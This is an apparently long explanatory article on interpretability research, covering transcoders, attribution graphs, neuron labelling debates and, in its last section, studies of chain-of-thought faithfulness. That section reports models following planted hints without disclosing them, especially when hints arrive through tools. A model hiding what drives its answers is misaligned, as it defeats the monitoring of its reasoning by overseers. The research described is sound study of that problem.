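Dictionaries can also divide concepts too finely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no item that was active on all twelve. Items became narrower as the dictionary grew. A specific item can also replace a general one in some cases, so that the general item covers, for example, US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

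### From dictionaries to circuits

A list of items does not show how one leads to another. These links are hard to trace because the original neurons lie between two layers' dictionaries, and each item typically spreads over many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this problem with transcoders, which take the input of an MLP layer and predict its output using a few active items. A transcoder therefore replaces the layer's computation instead of describing its activations. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

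Ameisen and colleagues extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If aₖ lists the active features at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

yₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where Dₖₗ holds the directions in which features from layer k write to layer l. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the team let the transcoder replace the MLP layers completely. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts, chosen from cases where the original model was right but not very confident.

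That is too inaccurate for tracing a single answer, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the original output. The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6.

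Drawing each contribution as an arrow produces an attribution graph. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and lowers by 20% the share of the behavior that the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph shows these steps:

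1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas.
2. The Dallas features activate features for Texas.
3. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which in turn activate features that favor naming a capital.
4. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital together activate features that favor the word "Austin".
5. "Austin" gets the highest score of all the possible next tokens.

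A direct shortcut to "Austin" operates alongside this route.

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They suppressed a group of features by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the normal value, then measured the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

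In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

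### Adding 36 and 59

The same method revealed a less familiar procedure for addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 using parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Combining the results of these paths gives 95.

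Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such "lookup" features. A feature computes a weighted sum before its non-linear function, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the sums that equal 5, it must also be active for at least one of the others. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers without an intermediate step, much as no weighted sum can compute "exclusive or".

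When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, and the feature helped it reach 1995. Swapping in the feature for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. This is better evidence of a reusable part than the addition problem alone, because the model used the feature without being asked to add.

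Addition also let the team check their labels, since they could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabeled several features when they had only example texts. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. No such complete list of cases exists for features related to refusing requests.

### What the graphs miss

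Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poetry examples. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme or the transcoder had missed the plan.

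Some failures come from keeping the attention patterns fixed. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features active after the letter B, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In another case, the model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words.

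The graphs also become less reliable across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the transcoder's version and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed much more in later layers. The tests on Dallas and addition are therefore stronger evidence for the main steps than for every arrow between them. The researchers also picked the layer where each intervention had the largest effect, which made a positive result more likely.

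### More than one circuit for the same behavior

A graph can match a model's behavior perfectly and still show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical model whose real steps the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a set of single steps, and the penalty on activity favored this.

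A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's first layer computes t, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its second layer computes u, which is 1 if t and x₃ are both 1. A faithful transcoder has one feature for t and another for u, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. But two different features in the first layer can produce the same outputs:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

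A is active only when all three inputs are 1, and it writes to the outputs of both layers. B is active only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, and it writes only to the first layer's output. This version is right for every input and never needs more than one active feature, so the penalty favors it. But its graph has no arrow from t to u, so it doesn't show that setting t to zero in the real network would turn u off.

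The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behavior. It was a one-week project, so how often this happens is unclear. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case, in which an ordinary transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version merged the repeated steps and hid this interaction. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may no longer show what the model does.

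Older methods of finding circuits have similar problems. They look for the smallest set of attention and MLP parts that can do a task with the rest of the network switched off. Sharkey and colleagues note that the faithfulness score depends on how researchers switch off the rest, and that a circuit can match the model on average but fit individual examples poorly. For the Dallas prompt, the swap from Texas to California is therefore more important evidence than the graph, because it changed the middle step in the original model.

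### Do the parts have practical uses?

By 2025, some researchers wanted to judge these methods by whether they helped with a task instead of by how sensible their parts looked. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better and required little computation. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

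Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on many data sets and under difficult conditions, such as few labeled examples. On average, probes built from autoencoder items did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. The autoencoders at first seemed to help find misleading correlations and badly labeled data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they compared them with a stronger method. They also warn that newer autoencoders, though better at reconstruction, were no more useful for such tasks.

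Supporters have several replies. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders may have other uses. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods, lists an October 2025 system that uses probes on autoencoder items to detect personal data for the Japanese internet company Rakuten. Anthropic has also continued to develop the method, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

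The most important reply is that a probe should win at tasks like detecting harmful intent, where somebody has already named the concept and labeled the examples. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools can test a hypothesis, but argue that thinking of the right one is often harder. For example, few people would have guessed that a model adds by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit.

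This is a good reason to keep methods that search without a list of concepts, but it doesn't show that their findings are complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would probably miss important computations in a safety check, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders describe the activations that pass through a network, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts should meet three conditions:

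- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behavior on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The pentagon network is an easy example. We can split its table of weights, W, into five tables, each with one feature's column and zeros elsewhere. The five tables add up to W, and when only feature 1 is present, the tables for the other four features contribute nothing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reports that the first version of the method largely recovered such parts in this kind of network, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

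Moving to language models took longer. Goodfire describes the early methods as too brittle and too computationally demanding to use beyond toy models, and presents the 2025 version as more stable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then divided up a small language model using a version called adversarial parameter decomposition. This method looks for parts that preserve the model's behavior even when many of the others are switched off, including in combinations chosen to disrupt that behavior. This is a stricter test than switching off everything outside a circuit in one fixed way.

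The method also divided the attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained, and the researchers built attribution graphs from the resulting parts. In their announcement, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models, but the model they used has only 67 million parameters, while the largest open models have trillions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, provides a small independent check. In that project, training only the one part whose label mentioned only German gave better results than training a wider selection. This suggests that the label described something real, although it is a single case.

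### Reading intermediate steps as words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which finds directions without training a dictionary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

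J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the weights that score the next token gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider", either next or later. Each direction is already labeled with its token, so researchers don't have to guess what to call it, as they do with dictionary items. But in the basic version of the method, concepts that need more than one token have no direction of their own.

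The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activations' coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3, with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

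On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which counts against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8". The result supports the conclusion from the Dallas prompt with a different method and many more questions.

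The paper compares these directions to a "global workspace", a term from brain research for a small store of information that many processes can use. At any moment, only about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the model's answers depend on this small share, the researchers found the middle step's direction by another method and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the workspace fixed.

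Other tasks bypass the workspace. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for a given task, so researchers need the swap to find out whether the model is using it.

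Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote invited commentaries on the work. Neel Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. The lens works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers, and it does not explain the large share of activity outside the workspace, including whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish.

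## Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, withdrew that conclusion. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread the best-known examples, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

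The debate that followed mixes three claims: that researchers can label neurons accurately, that they can follow circuits from one neuron to the next, and that they understand whole models. Researchers could label neurons accurately and still be unable to follow the circuits, or follow a few circuits without understanding the whole model.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Olah and colleagues looked for a property shared by the cat faces, cat legs and fronts of cars that activate one neuron, and found none. Cammarata's team now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. A Chinese news article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the evidence. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all raise the neuron's activation. Round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

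The older pictures were misleading because feature visualization searches for the image that raises a neuron's activation most. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the search tended to add whiskers and fur, even for neurons that detect something else. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that lower the activation as far as possible. These images help show what a neuron detects because a detector of V shapes might respond negatively to a ball, while there is no particular reason that a detector of cats and cars would.

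The V shape explains the flames and the fireboat, which "cats and cars" does not, but it is a less obvious explanation for the furry legs in Olah and colleagues' pictures.

The other famous example was the car detector in InceptionV1, whose information spreads over several "dog" neurons in the next layer. Cammarata's team traced gradients and switched parts of the network off, and concluded that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has matching left and right sides. According to 高, the pictures for these neurons had shown dogs because dogs were far more common than cars in the training data. The information that a car faces forwards then passes to later neurons for both cars and dogs.

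Under the superposition hypothesis, some later neuron should recover "car" from the combined activity of the dog neurons. Cammarata found none that does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. This removes the main example from real image networks, but it doesn't affect the proof that small artificial networks can learn superposition.

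### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers "overflow". He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version are easy to interpret.

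He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This doesn't fit the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

The pentagon experiment could not have shown this. Its five features occurred independently of one another, so none were more closely related than others, and the network had no natural group to merge. Photographs contain many related things, and a small network loses little by merging sedans with sports cars.

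The result does not show that the original network was clean. Cammarata accepts that its architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, but he found that even the least readable neurons had spread into neighboring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. Image classifiers also have an easier task than language models, which must handle millions of names, facts and phrases.

### Two poles and their offshoots

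Neurons in many recent language models have a more complicated formula than a ReLU neuron. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here h is the residual stream at one token, and g and u are two lists of learned weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor, SiLU(g·h), therefore works as a gate, and the second, u·h, supplies a size and a sign. If g·h is 4 and u·h is −3, the activation a is about −11.8. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

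A neuron's positive and negative activations are called its poles. The poles can have different jobs, so "one job per pole" still allows two jobs per neuron.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The median neuron in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

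The studies behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise does not measure a change in neurons alone. The new figure also depends on how many weak activations an auditor counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as offshoots of its main function or as extra functions. Limits in the tool can also make a neuron's functions seem unrelated. Those of the *Titanic* neuron did until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Their tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score.

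He explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an example from images, where a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round objects, to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

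A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a plausible story invented afterwards is poor evidence. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training are much better evidence because they show whether the meanings appeared in the proposed order. Cammarata says that watching neurons develop during training has supported his explanation in every case he has checked. Even when a neuron's history makes sense, its activation can be ambiguous, and people still need to find out whether the model has detected flowers or broccoli.

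### How well do the labels predict?

In November, Cammarata's colleagues tested labels more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3, and first checked whether weak activations matter. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in each layer's chosen experts (blocks of neurons) to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this increase would typically lower the probability given to the correct next token by about 6%.

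This comparison with the intact model supports ignoring weak activations when explaining what the model does with ordinary text. It provides much less evidence about rare behavior, because a model that follows a dangerous instruction once in a million tokens could lose or keep that behavior with no visible effect on the average.

The team then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because a description can be too broad and still do well. If a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description says "US states", random text will rarely reveal the mistake, since few random passages mention any state. Testing the description would require passages about other states, such as Utah or Ohio. The 95% accuracy therefore shows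 that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but not that they are exact.

A harder test used the description to simulate how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the simulated activations. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 was restorable, the substitution would lower the loss by 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase. This test supports a stronger conclusion than the 95% figure does, because the description must match how strongly the neuron responds as well as what it responds to, and the test measures the effect on the model's own predictions.

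The agents could also use descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions include real triggers for the neurons, though they may leave out others.

Tigges and colleagues also traced what activates each neuron and what the neuron affects, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

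It also helps to compare neurons with parts of the network that have no special role, such as randomly chosen directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods that have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. If auditors found "one main job" for 85% of randomly chosen directions in Qwen3-32B, finding one for 90% of neurons would be very little evidence that neurons are especially readable.

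### What a neuron writes

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at w, the list of numbers that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read w with the Jacobian lens, a method that shows which words a change in the stream makes more likely.

One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

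Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

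These findings make some apparently polysemantic neurons look much simpler. But "adds John" only describes what a neuron does, and a complete label also has to cover when it does it. The readings also depend on the lens. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some token positions add noise to the average used to build the lens, and described an improved version that discards much of that noise.

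### Can people follow the circuits?

Before Cammarata's essay, researchers at Transluce, an organization that develops tools for understanding AI, had already traced circuits directly through neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their method uses gradients to find which neurons affect an answer. Because the neurons belong to the original model, a circuit traced this way doesn't need the "error nodes" that account for what a transcoder fails to reproduce.

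This weakens a practical argument for dictionaries, that circuits made of neurons would be impractically large. It does not make all of a model's circuits readable from its weights, because the neurons are connected through a residual stream much narrower than the layers it connects. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, and all 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular.

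Suppose a neuron reads one direction in that stream. A neuron that writes in exactly that direction, with an activation of 1, adds 1 to the reading. An unrelated neuron with the same activation writes in a random direction and typically adds or subtracts about 0.016. If 100 unrelated neurons are equally active, their contributions typically add up to about 0.16, which is tolerable. With 10,000, they add up to about 1.6, which is more than the real signal.

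*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer. It defines an interference weight as a connection between two readable parts that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Two parts that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which a person reading the weights would mistake for part of a circuit. The researchers score each weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps, hoping to remove the misleading ones.

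Tracing a single prompt avoids part of this difficulty, because only the parts active on that prompt matter. The harder goal is to describe the circuits in a way that holds for every prompt, as a program's source code holds for every input.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are near full capacity. She gives four reasons:

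- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has much more need for compression.
- A network could spend some of its capacity on correcting the errors, but this would probably not be worthwhile.
- Parameter decomposition, the method that divides a model's weights into parts, has found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Her position fits the evidence well because it explains how people could label most neurons correctly and still struggle to work out from the weights which neurons affect which. The last reason is the weakest for large models, because researchers have tested that decomposition only on a small model.

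### More neurons in larger models

If a model needs only a few neurons for each token, people have fewer labels to read. Tigges and colleagues measured this in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss could rise by the same 2.9%.

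In dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families showed the same trend.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
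| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per label, a person would need about a month to read the 286,000 labels for a single token. This is a serious objection to the idea that sparsity makes large models easy to read. But a larger model may use more concepts, each with its own neuron, so the number of labels isn't evidence that the neurons are tangled. Arora and colleagues' work also suggests that a circuit for one answer may involve far fewer neurons than the model needs to predict the next token well.

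Tigges and colleagues also report that the 92.2% figure excludes a block of neurons they left untouched, a "shared expert" that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

Another objection is that the router, which decides which experts in a mixture-of-experts model process each token, can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly punctuation to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in punctuation, even if it would respond to many other tokens. To test this, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups of similar tokens chosen by a standard clustering algorithm. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from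 sorting the tokens.

Nobody has yet reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The effect may be smaller there, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. Routing can't explain Cammarata's 90% for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense. A planned follow-up to the 23-model study would test that figure with its own neuron labels.

### Do labels add up to an understood model?

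Skeptics have mostly objected to the broadest reading of the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports their views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

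Potts's criticism applies more to the essay than to the work published since, because Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap tested their labels by changing the models. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right because they count different things. Even if each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons had a perfect label, there would still be the attention layers to explain, and about 100 billion pairs in which a neuron in an earlier layer might affect one in a later layer. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

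Labels that work on ordinary text may also fail in the situations that worry safety researchers most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests judging an explanation by whether people learn more from it about what a model will do than they would from reading the prompt.

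Neurons have met that standard in at least some cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. Without any labeled examples, they detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

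## Can a model simply be asked for its reasons?

An SVM outputs only a number, but a language model can answer questions about its decisions. It generates those answers the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process requires them to match the computation behind the decision. For example, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, but its attribution graph showed parallel paths instead.

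An explanation given after an answer can't have influenced that answer. Reasoning models instead write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the written steps can shape the answer, much as notes on paper help a person with long division. But a model can also write steps that it doesn't use. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

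- The model has already settled on an answer, and the text only justifies it. Researchers can insert something that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the tokens, but what it computes while writing them differs from what they describe. Researchers can remove or alter steps and check whether the answer changes as it should.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model does worse.

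Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from the first kind of test, which works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to D.
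4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint. Another language model usually does the checking.

If 100 answers change and the reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct option influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a disclosure rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

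Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of disclosure was broader, and the model may have been updated. Across all the models, the disclosure rate was 69.7% under one method of judging and 82.6% under another, using the same 10,276 cases. We can therefore learn little about a model from a single rate, and comparisons within one study are more useful. In Young's study, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models disclosed a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but disclosed a false claim that they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

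Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by planting a wrong answer in information attached to each question. They measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

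Whether a model discloses a hint's influence also depends on where the hint came from, which matters for AI agents that read emails and files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with hints about the user's views, including in a scenario about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Among answers that matched the user's views, it measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models stated this less often when the hint came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

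### Is the reasoning false or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete, because a short text can't describe everything that happens in a network. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

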